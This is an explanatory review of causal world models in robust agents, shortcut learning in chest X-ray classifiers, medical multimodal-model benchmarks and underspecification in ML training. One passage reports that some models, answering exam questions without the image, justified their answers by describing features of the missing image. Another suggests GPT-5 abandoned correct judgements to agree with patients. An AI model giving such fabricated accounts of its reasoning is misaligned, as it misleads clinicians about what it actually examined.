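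Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They calculated the best decision for each shift, but chose between the two decisions at random whenever the worse one was also within the regret bound. Even when the bound was 30% of the difference in expected score between the two decisions, the reconstruction identified the correct causal structure about 90% of the time. The experiment used no trained networks, so it doesn't test whether real systems meet the theorem's conditions.

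### Agents that know what has changed

The agent in the theorem receives a description of the shift along with its usual inputs. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot relearn the job by experimenting on the patients, so the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

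*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which adopts this definition of an agent, gives a simpler example. An agent uses several instruments to answer questions about the weather. If it knows that somebody has interfered with the wind measurement, it ignores a reading of "no wind" and relies on the other instruments or on how often the wind blows.

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the theorem models agents poorly because its agent in effect receives a description of each shift from outside the world. Real agents detect changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to an unknown shift is harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that can adapt without the description would do equally well if it received the description and ignored it,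 so the theorem covers this agent too.

The reply is logically sound, but for many tasks no such agent can exist. The best guess is a low birth rate if somebody has just released the storks and a high one otherwise, but a forecaster that sees only storks cannot tell which is the case, so it has to give the same answer in both. An ordinary predictor can therefore meet the theorem's conditions only if its inputs show which shift has happened, as earlier customers' purchases can show whether the sun is out.

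Two papers study agents that must work out for themselves what has shifted. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) assumes the agent already has a causal model, and shows how it can plan by keeping probabilities over the current state of the world and the shifts that may have occurred. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what a competent agent must know if it sees only its own history. Anything it knows about how its current surroundings work must then be in its memory, and the paper studies when an observer could decode from that memory how those surroundings respond to interventions.

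### Why a few shifts are not enough

One decision under one shift gives only an inequality. If the agent in the guessing game says "yes" at q = 0.2, then p could be anything from 0.625 to 1. To find p exactly, the observer must watch the agent across the whole range of q, and to find the graph, the observer must repeat this for many combinations of fixed variables.

An agent can also have zero regret on several shifts without any information about the hidden cause. Suppose a forecaster follows the rule "guess a high birth rate if storks are present, unless somebody put them there". In the original country, this rule gives the best guess for regions with and without storks, and it still does if somebody releases storks everywhere or removes them everywhere. The rule contains nothing about rural and urban regions, and it fails in the second country, where only a tenth of regions are rural and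 the chance of a high birth rate in regions with storks is 35%.

Success at three new hospitals would show that a diagnostic model copes with three shifts, but Richens and Everitt's theorem requires success under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including the hidden ones. They expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would reveal some causal knowledge but not the complete graph, and they leave open how much a given set would reveal.

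### What the theorem implies about training

The theorem does not show that ERM, or any other training method, produces an agent with low regret under all these shifts. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, because no agent can adapt to all of them without one. But they add that this incentive is not enough if the causal model cannot be identified from the training data.

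The theorem implies that limits on what data can reveal are also limits on training. If a training method produced an agent with low regret under every shift, an observer could reconstruct the causal graph from the agent's policies. The method computed those policies from the training data, so the data and the method's assumptions must together have been enough to determine the graph. If stork and birth counts fit several graphs, no method can guarantee low regret under every shift from those counts alone. In this respect, the theorem strengthens the argument that more data cannot reveal a hidden cause.

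Richens and Everitt illustrate the limit with a classifier whose labels cause its inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Labelled records from one population don't generally show which causes which. Unlabelled records from a second population can help if the shift between the populations acted on the disease. Making the disease more common also makes the symptoms more common if the disease causes them, but would leave them unchanged if they caused the disease. The learner can draw this inference only if it knows which variable the shift acted on.

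### Information in behaviour and models inside the agent

The reconstruction uses only the agent's choices, so it cannot show how the agent arrives at them. An enormous table listing the best policy for every shift would satisfy the theorem just as well as a system that reasons about causes would. In the conference version of their paper, Richens and Everitt called learning such a policy "functionally equivalent" to learning the causal graph and its probabilities. They changed this in a later version to "informationally equivalent", which fits the proof better.

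The LessWrong post makes the related criticism that "world model" suggests a part of the agent that represents the world, while the theorem concerns only behaviour. The reconstructed graph also depends on which variables the observer chooses. An observer could question the same person or language model about sodium intake, blood pressure and the stiffness of arteries, or about eating habits, the risk of heart disease and life expectancy. The two lists would give different graphs, and neither graph would have to match the concepts the person or model uses. The post still considers the method valuable for finding the causal beliefs that an agent's choices imply, though these beliefs need not be true unless the agent's regret is low.

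Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous". Researchers apply it to learned simulators and video generators, among other things, and even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. The theorem shows that the information is available in the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't locate a representation in the activations or show how the agent uses it.

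### Agents that act on the world

The 2024 theorem does not cover tasks in which the agent's decision changes the environment that determines its score, so it excludes most robots and game players. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan did so in 2025 for sequential decision problems.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that act repeatedly, but they vary the goal rather than the environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.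 An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate the probability P of each transition from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent that is optimal on goals with up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.10. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the bound rises to 0.14. For an optimal agent on goals with up to 201 steps, the bound is 0.05. An agent that can handle very long goals must therefore carry accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails. Rare transitions are an exception, because a small absolute error can be large compared with a small probability.

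The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability, and the agent must choose in advance between two goals: that the door opens at most k times in n pulls, or that it opens more than k times. A good agent changes its choice when k/n is close to that probability. With a single step, the agent's choice between two levers shows which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent optimal only for immediate goals reveals nothing definite about any transition probability.

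They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The observer's average error was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The method may therefore work in practice under a weaker condition than the theorem's, although this environment was very small.

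Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and one influences the other within each time step. An agent that can predict the next values of both from the current state and its own action can plan for any goal without knowing which influences which. The direction matters once somebody else begins to set X.

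The 2025 theorem also has little bearing on hidden causes, because it assumes the agent sees the whole state. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent that sees only part of the state would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such agents, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) develops related theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty.

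## Medical image models that answer from the wrong evidence

Nobody can test a medical image model under every shift that Richens and Everitt's theorem requires. Researchers usually test it on held-out images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and sometimes on images from one or two other hospitals.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran what they believed was the first test of whether networks trained on X-rays still work on images from other hospitals. They collected 112,120 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one convolutional network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and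 kept the Indiana images for testing.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
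| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the hospitals were tested separately. Within each hospital, it did about as well as the model trained there alone. Its combined score was high largely because it ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH.

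A rule that ignores the X-ray and scores each patient by the hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Because the rule gives only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of these two shares, or about 0.86.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore mostly due to the combined test overstating the model's skill by rewarding it for recognising the hospital, rather than to a loss of skill at reading X-rays. The model trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than the other two models, although the estimates are rough because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

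Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

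Like a successful probe, this shows only that the information is available. To test whether a pneumonia model would use it, Zech and colleagues changed the training data. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
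|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the two training hospitals, recognising the hospital didn't help, and the model did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When the rates were unequal, the model clearly did better at the training hospitals and apparently did worse in Indiana, though there were too few Indiana cases to be sure how much worse. Since the researchers set the rates themselves, this is good evidence that the models used the hospital's marks because those marks predicted pneumonia.

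### Why hospital marks predicted disease

The metal token was associated with pneumonia because the hospital influenced both the image's appearance and the chance of a pneumonia label. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, and Zech and colleagues believe many of the NIH patients were too. The labels also differed. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

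On the pooled data, a model is correct to use the hospital as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia are the odds at that hospital multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the lungs. If an X-ray shows signs that are ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, the probability of pneumonia is about 84% at Mount Sinai and 11% at NIH. ERM therefore favours a model that distinguishes between the hospitals.

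The same calculation gives about 9% in Indiana, where 1% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label. But if an Indiana image resembles Mount Sinai's in some way, the model may report a probability closer to 84%. As in the second stork country, the evidence in the lungs could mean the same as before, while the model's output reflects the wrong rate of disease.

Developing a separate model for each hospital doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference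 in the images only when they looked through them themselves.

AUC can hide an error in the assumed disease rate. If a model overestimates the odds for every patient at a new hospital by the same factor, the patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change. The error matters when doctors use a fixed cut-off to decide which patients to flag.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found this pattern in two networks trained on NIH data. One network's average AUC over eight findings was 0.857 at NIH and 0.824 at Stanford Hospital. But with the cut-offs chosen at NIH, it flagged 42% of patients with fluid in the lungs at NIH and under 1% at Stanford. On ten findings at two hospitals in Hanoi, the same network's average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because panels of five radiologists had produced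 more accurate labels there. These results show that a model can rank patients well at a new hospital and still miss nearly all cases of a condition. Because patients, machines and labelling also differed between hospitals, the study doesn't establish that hospital marks caused the missed cases.

### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, X-rays of infected patients were scarce, and many research groups took positive and negative cases from separate collections. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined what networks learn from such data.

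They built a dataset like those in the published work. It took its positive cases from 408 X-rays that another project had gathered from scientific articles and websites, and its negative cases from the NIH collection. Every systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" in a 2021 article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school. A model could get every training example right by recognising the source, whereas with the Mount Sinai and NIH data it still had to use the lungs to tell apart patients from the same hospital.

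The models did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Valencia data, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region. They expected fewer shortcuts, but these models also did much worse on images from other sources. The negative cases came from one hospital and the positive cases from several, over different periods, so the two groups could still differ in ways unrelated to the disease.

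A fall in accuracy can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler models had the same problem. The labels could also have changed in meaning, because the Valencia hospitals diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests, and an infected patient may have a normal X-ray. But accuracy still fell when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

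To find the shortcuts, the researchers used saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left and right markers, arrows or edges of the image. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive and vice versa. It changed the markers and image borders, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19. The altered images reliably fooled the original models.

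Direct edits to the images gave stronger evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds for the negative image more than the marker did, and none lowered the odds for the positive image as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, also raised the odds sharply. Because these edits changed the suspected shortcut but left the lungs unchanged, they show that the model used the markers in these images, though not how often it did so across the whole dataset.

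DeGrave and colleagues trained their own models from published descriptions. Such models can vary because training is partly random, a problem that also affects networks for retinal and skin images. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they eventually tested hundreds of models and found that choice of architecture had little effect. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) describes tests of three published models. All had AUCs above 0.93 on the public COVIDx benchmark, but they did clearly worse on outside data and could not tell the classes apart on realistic hospital images.

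Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used networks that could respond only to particular image properties, such as sharpness or contrast. These networks could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, so that a model can't infer the diagnosis by recognising the hospital.

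These failures probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### What outside tests and heatmaps can miss

A model may pass a test at a new hospital because its shortcut works there too. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, and both abilities carried over to new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, for example, a model can gain accuracy in both by recognising men. The researchers also found some of the same differences in patient positioning in both datasets. They concluded that even the half of the model's performance that carried over to new hospitals was partly due to shortcuts.

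Some shortcuts could work at every hospital and still be of little use. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, and the tube will be a good predictor wherever doctors use this treatment. But the model may miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, those who arrive at an emergency department without a tube. The disease leads to the treatment that the model detects, so the correlation breaks only when doctors use the model before treatment.

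Developers often show a heatmap beside each prediction so that doctors can notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether these heatmaps help identify individual mistakes. They measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence. The detector's AUC improved by no more than about 0.01 at any of the three sites.

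For one network, the relation between heatmaps and errors even reversed between NIH and Hanoi. At a given level of confidence, predictions with heatmaps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi, so the detector fitted at NIH did worse in Hanoi with the heatmaps than without them. A heatmap also shows only which parts of an image influenced a prediction, and a model that relies on the chest area can still be responding to image contrast or a tube. Heatmaps can help researchers find suspected shortcuts across many images, as they did in the COVID-19 study, but edits like the marker exchange are a better test of whether a model uses those shortcuts.

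### Exam questions without their images

Multimodal language models accept both text and images, so the written question that accompanies an image is another possible source of misleading evidence. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested how such models answer medical exam questions. Each question combines a short description of a patient with one or more images and a choice of answers. The main tests used questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

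The table gives the percentage of correct answers in three of the tests. The first compares scores on 743 NEJM questions with and without the images. The second does the same for 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. The third replaces the images in 40 questions so that a different answer becomes correct. All scores are from 2025.

| Model | 743 questions, with / without image | 175 questions, with / without image | 40 questions, original / swapped image |
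|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89 / 67.56 | 66.28 / 37.71 | 83.3 / 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95 / 65.01 | 67.43 / 37.14 | 80.8 / 47.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.89 / 67.03 | 61.71 / 37.71 | 76.7 / 52.5 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.91 / 66.49 | 58.86 / 33.71 | 71.7 / 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.90 / 37.28 | 46.29 / 3.43 | 36.7 / 41.7 |

The first test measures how much of a model's score depends on the images. GPT-5 kept more than four-fifths of its score without them. This is not necessarily a fault, because a patient's age, symptoms and laboratory results may be enough for a doctor to answer. On a similar set of questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5 fell only from 86.59% to 82.91% without the images, and clinicians rated those questions as mostly answerable from the text. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

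The second test rules out this explanation. Gu and colleagues chose questions whose text gave no clue to the answer, and some asked little more than what the diagnosis was. Random guessing among five options would get 20% right, or 35 questions. GPT-5 got 66 right without seeing any images. GPT-4o scored below chance because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the best response when the image is missing.

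### Memory, base rates and clues in the options

GPT-5's 31 additional correct answers could have come from memory. Many of the questions are available online, and Gu and colleagues accept that they may have been in the models' training data. The models could also have used how common each disease is, or patterns in how people write exam questions, such as often making the wrong options resemble the correct one.

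Another test helps separate these explanations. Gu and colleagues kept the correct answer but replaced the wrong options with options from other questions. Answering without images, GPT-5 scored 37.71% with the original options, 33.14% with one replaced, and 20.00%, exactly chance, with all four replaced. A model that remembered the correct diagnosis for a question should still have chosen it from the new list. The result is therefore evidence against the model having simply memorised the answers, although it might have memorised questions together with their full lists of options and failed to recognise them when the options changed.

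The result is consistent with the models using either base rates or clues in the options. The new options were diagnoses from the same exam, so the correct answer would no longer stand out as the most common disease or as the one the other options resembled. Using base rates is reasonable here, because the models were instructed to reply only with one of the options, and a doctor who had to choose without seeing the image would also pick the most likely disease. But a correct guess made this way doesn't show that the model can read the image.

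Gu and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options. Without images, GPT-5's score fell by ten questions, from 37.71% to 32.00%, and they take this as evidence that the model relied on answer positions. With images, shuffling raised its score by eight questions, which they say may be due to chance. The smaller effects in these tests are therefore weak evidence.

Some models chose the correct answer without an image and, when asked to explain it, justified it by describing features of the missing image. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model had found the disease in the picture.

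### Changing the correct answer by changing the image

Gu and colleagues tested whether a model's answer changes with the image when the text stays the same. For each of 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They conclude that many models rely on learned pairings of images and answers instead of interpreting the image.

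The scores also show that GPT-5 did use the images. If it had ignored them, it would have kept giving its original answers. Those were right 83.3% of the time, so at most 16.7% could have matched the new correct options. It reached 51.7%, so the new images must have changed its answer on at least a third of the questions. Its score on the 175 questions with images also rose from 66.28% to 90.86% when the wrong options came from other questions. GPT-5 could usually tell what an image showed when the alternatives were unrelated, but had more difficulty when they were similar diseases.

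The new images may have been harder, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. A journal chooses a quiz image because it shows a disease well, and a substitute may be less clear. Counting how often the models' wrong answers matched the original answers would help settle this. If a model usually kept the original answer, the text or the options were probably guiding it, whereas errors spread over all the options would suggest the images were difficult.

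GPT-4o's score rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%, which is some evidence that the new images were not much harder in general. But its score on the originals was so low that it had little room to fall. The stronger models may also have seen the original images with their answers in training. In that case, their scores on the originals were too high, and those on the new images are a better measure of their ability.

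The newer models still did better under the stricter conditions, which Gu and colleagues describe as evidence of real but modest gains. GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o by 20 points on the 175 questions with their images and by 10 points on the swapped images. Gu and colleagues also claim that newer models can be more brittle, but they measure this by each model's fall from its own starting score, and a model that starts higher can fall further. GPT-5 lost 32 points when the images were swapped and GPT-4o lost none, but GPT-5 was still more accurate.

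### Stress tests in 2026

Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested newer models for similar problems, using only text, in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. They gave seven models 240 medical cases, first in a clean form and then in a form closer to how patients talk, with irrelevant details, emotional language or events out of order. On clean cases that asked which problem was most urgent, five of the seven models each got 39 of 40 right.

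In one group of 40 cases, the patient's account contradicted the medical evidence. For example, a patient denied drinking alcohol although blood tests indicated liver damage from alcohol. GPT-5 reversed nine of its correct judgements, or 27%, while Qwen3-Max reversed 15%, Gemini 3 Pro 10% and DeepSeek 6%. Patients' reports are usually good evidence, so a model that relies on them will be right in most cases, but here the blood tests were more reliable. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 reversed its judgements because its training rewarded agreeable answers, but this is a guess, since their experiment didn't vary that training.

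Two versions of a small Qwen model differed only in that one had additional training on medical text. That version reversed 50% of its correct judgements in the contradictory cases, compared with 27% for the original. The medical training therefore made this model worse at weighing conflicting evidence.

A low reversal rate is not always a good sign. A compressed version of another Qwen model reversed only 5% of its judgements, but it also extracted little useful information from cases with irrelevant details, so it may have barely responded to the changes.

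Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven newer systems on real patients' images, mostly X-rays of bones and joints. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Across 32 cases, the systems passed 47 of 224 evaluations, or 21%. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed five cases, and Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed seven each.

This low score is not comparable to the scores on journal questions. The physicians selected cases that they expected to defeat pattern matching, such as an X-ray with a second fracture that is easy to overlook. A correct choice also counted as a failure if the reasoning behind it was wrong. The set is small. FutrBridge, a company that employs one of the authors, invites AI developers to test their models on the unpublished cases, so it has an interest in a benchmark that current models fail.

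Some of the failures resemble those in the earlier studies. One case paired an image with a deliberately misleading patient history, and the physicians' list of recurring errors includes trusting such a history over the image. Six cases appeared as both multiple-choice and open questions, with the same patient and image. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a system passed one version and failed the other. Each system answered each version only once, so some of these differences may reflect variation between runs.

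The systems also tended to make the same mistakes. On nine of the eleven multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to similar training data, but they had selected cases with a misleading feature, which could lead even independently trained systems to the same answer. Either way, agreement between systems is not good evidence that they have read an image correctly.

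## Identically trained models that fail in different ways

Models trained in the same way sometimes do equally well on ordinary tests but make different errors when conditions change. The pneumonia networks' fault, however, would probably recur if the training were repeated, because they used hospital marks that helped them predict the training labels.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, traced this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors with about the same held-out performance, even when the training data and model family stay fixed. F\* is the set of predictors whose expected loss on the training distribution is close to the lowest possible. ERM returns one member of F\*, and an ordinary held-out test can't show which member will do best on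 other distributions.

The random seed can affect which member ERM returns. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. Developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another.

### When the shortcut is optional

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the shortcut lowers the training error. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph didn't show, so a predictor needs the ink to reach the lowest possible training error. Every predictor that reaches that minimum will therefore do worse on unmarked lesions.

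In an underspecified problem, some predictor reaches the same low error without using the shortcut, but the training objective does not favour that predictor. Removing the shortcut therefore does not reduce accuracy on ordinary tests, and models trained with different seeds may rely on the shortcut to different degrees.

D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch with five seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested them on sentences that mentioned a person by profession and gave enough information to settle the pronoun without assuming anyone's gender. They measured how closely each model's preferences followed the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy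 on the ordinary test. Every model therefore relied on gender to some extent, but high accuracy did not require strong reliance on it.

The problem also affects much simpler models. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, which makes it hard to tell a variant that affects the eye from its neighbours. Each predictor used a different selection of variants from these groups. All 1,000 did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so choosing the best predictor on British data would have helped little in finding one that worked for the others.

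### Early data from an epidemic

A standard model of epidemics shows how this happens even when the model family is exactly right. It divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI.

Here β is the infection rate and γ the recovery rate, so an infected person stays infectious for 1/γ days on average. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1. The second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − γ. We can estimate β − γ from early case counts, but not β and γ separately.

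| | β = 0.50, γ = 0.25 | β = 0.30, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average infectious period | 4 days | 20 days |
| New infections per case at the start (β/γ) | 2 | 6 |
| Share of people infected at the peak | 15% | 53% |

The last row comes from the formula 1 − (1 + ln r)/r, where r = β/γ. A health service could fit the early counts perfectly and still expect a peak less than a third of the true one.

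In a simulation of this kind, D'Amour and colleagues generated an epidemic from the equations and fitted the two rates to its early infections by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. Two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks "orders of magnitude apart". This gap is much larger than the one in the table, but the same equations allow it. For example, if people were infectious for only ten hours and early growth were still 0.25 per day, under 0.5% of the population would be infected at the peak.

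The fitted values depended on where gradient descent started. Once β − γ matches the observed growth, the error is near its minimum and the parameters stop changing, so a search that starts with a long infectious period tends to end with one.

Later counts would help distinguish the two cases, but more precise counts from the same early weeks would barely help. By the time 1% of the population is infected, the daily growth rate has fallen to about 0.240 in the first case and 0.246 in the second, and the gap keeps widening. Doctors can settle the question sooner by measuring whether patients stay infectious for four days or twenty. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists who advise governments use this kind of outside evidence to constrain their models.

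### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. A stratified test divides an ordinary test set by a feature, such as patients' skin type, and compares the model's performance across the groups. A shifted test measures performance on data that differ from the training data in a particular way, such as X-rays from another hospital or photographs with simulated snow. A contrastive test changes individual inputs and checks whether the output changes as it should, as when researchers swapped the left/right markers of two chest X-rays.

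To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained a model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed. They checked that the models did about equally well on ordinary data, then compared them on stress tests. A fall in average performance shows that the shift is hard, while large differences between the models show that the training procedure did not determine how they behave under it.

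For example, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, differed only in their random seeds. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A larger network, first trained on 300 million images, was more accurate on both tests, but the standard deviation across its copies was still 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

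### Eye photographs from a new camera

One of the medical studies used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, in eye photographs. Its developers had trained it first on everyday photographs and then on eye photographs from the United States and India. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the second stage ten times, changing only the random starting weights. They compared the ten models on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

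The models' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Chance variation from the smaller test set probably does not explain the difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). For two of the models, the relationship between predicted probability and the actual rate of disease was nearly the same on all four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the fifth. A hospital with that camera could have received either model, since both had the same training and the same ordinary test results.

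A similar experiment with ten models for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between models more than expected for one skin type (p = 0.03), but chance could explain the variation for the other three tested. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or less about 11% of the time by chance alone. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

### Kidney injury and the time of a blood test

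The study of health records used a network that predicts, every six hours, whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent cell (the unit the network uses to process a sequence).

Doctors diagnose kidney injury by measuring creatinine in the blood. Most patients have this test during a routine morning check, while those who need closer monitoring may have more tests later. Among patients tested between midnight and noon, 5% to 6% of the predictions were for someone who would develop kidney injury. Among those tested between noon and midnight, the figure was about 9%, although the overall rate hardly changed during the day. The time of a test is therefore a sign of how worried the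 doctors were, but it would mean something else at a hospital that schedules its tests differently.

In one stress test, the researchers shifted the recorded times by a fixed amount. In a second, they also removed blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury. Neither change altered the relevant measurements, so a model that relied on the patient's physiology should have given much the same predictions.

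Each model's score reflects how many of its warnings were correct and how many cases it caught, averaged over different thresholds. A perfect score is 100. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the 15 models.

| Original time of day | Unchanged records | Times shifted | Times shifted and tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 am | 1.21 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| 6 am to noon | 1.14 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
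| Noon to 6 pm | 1.22 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
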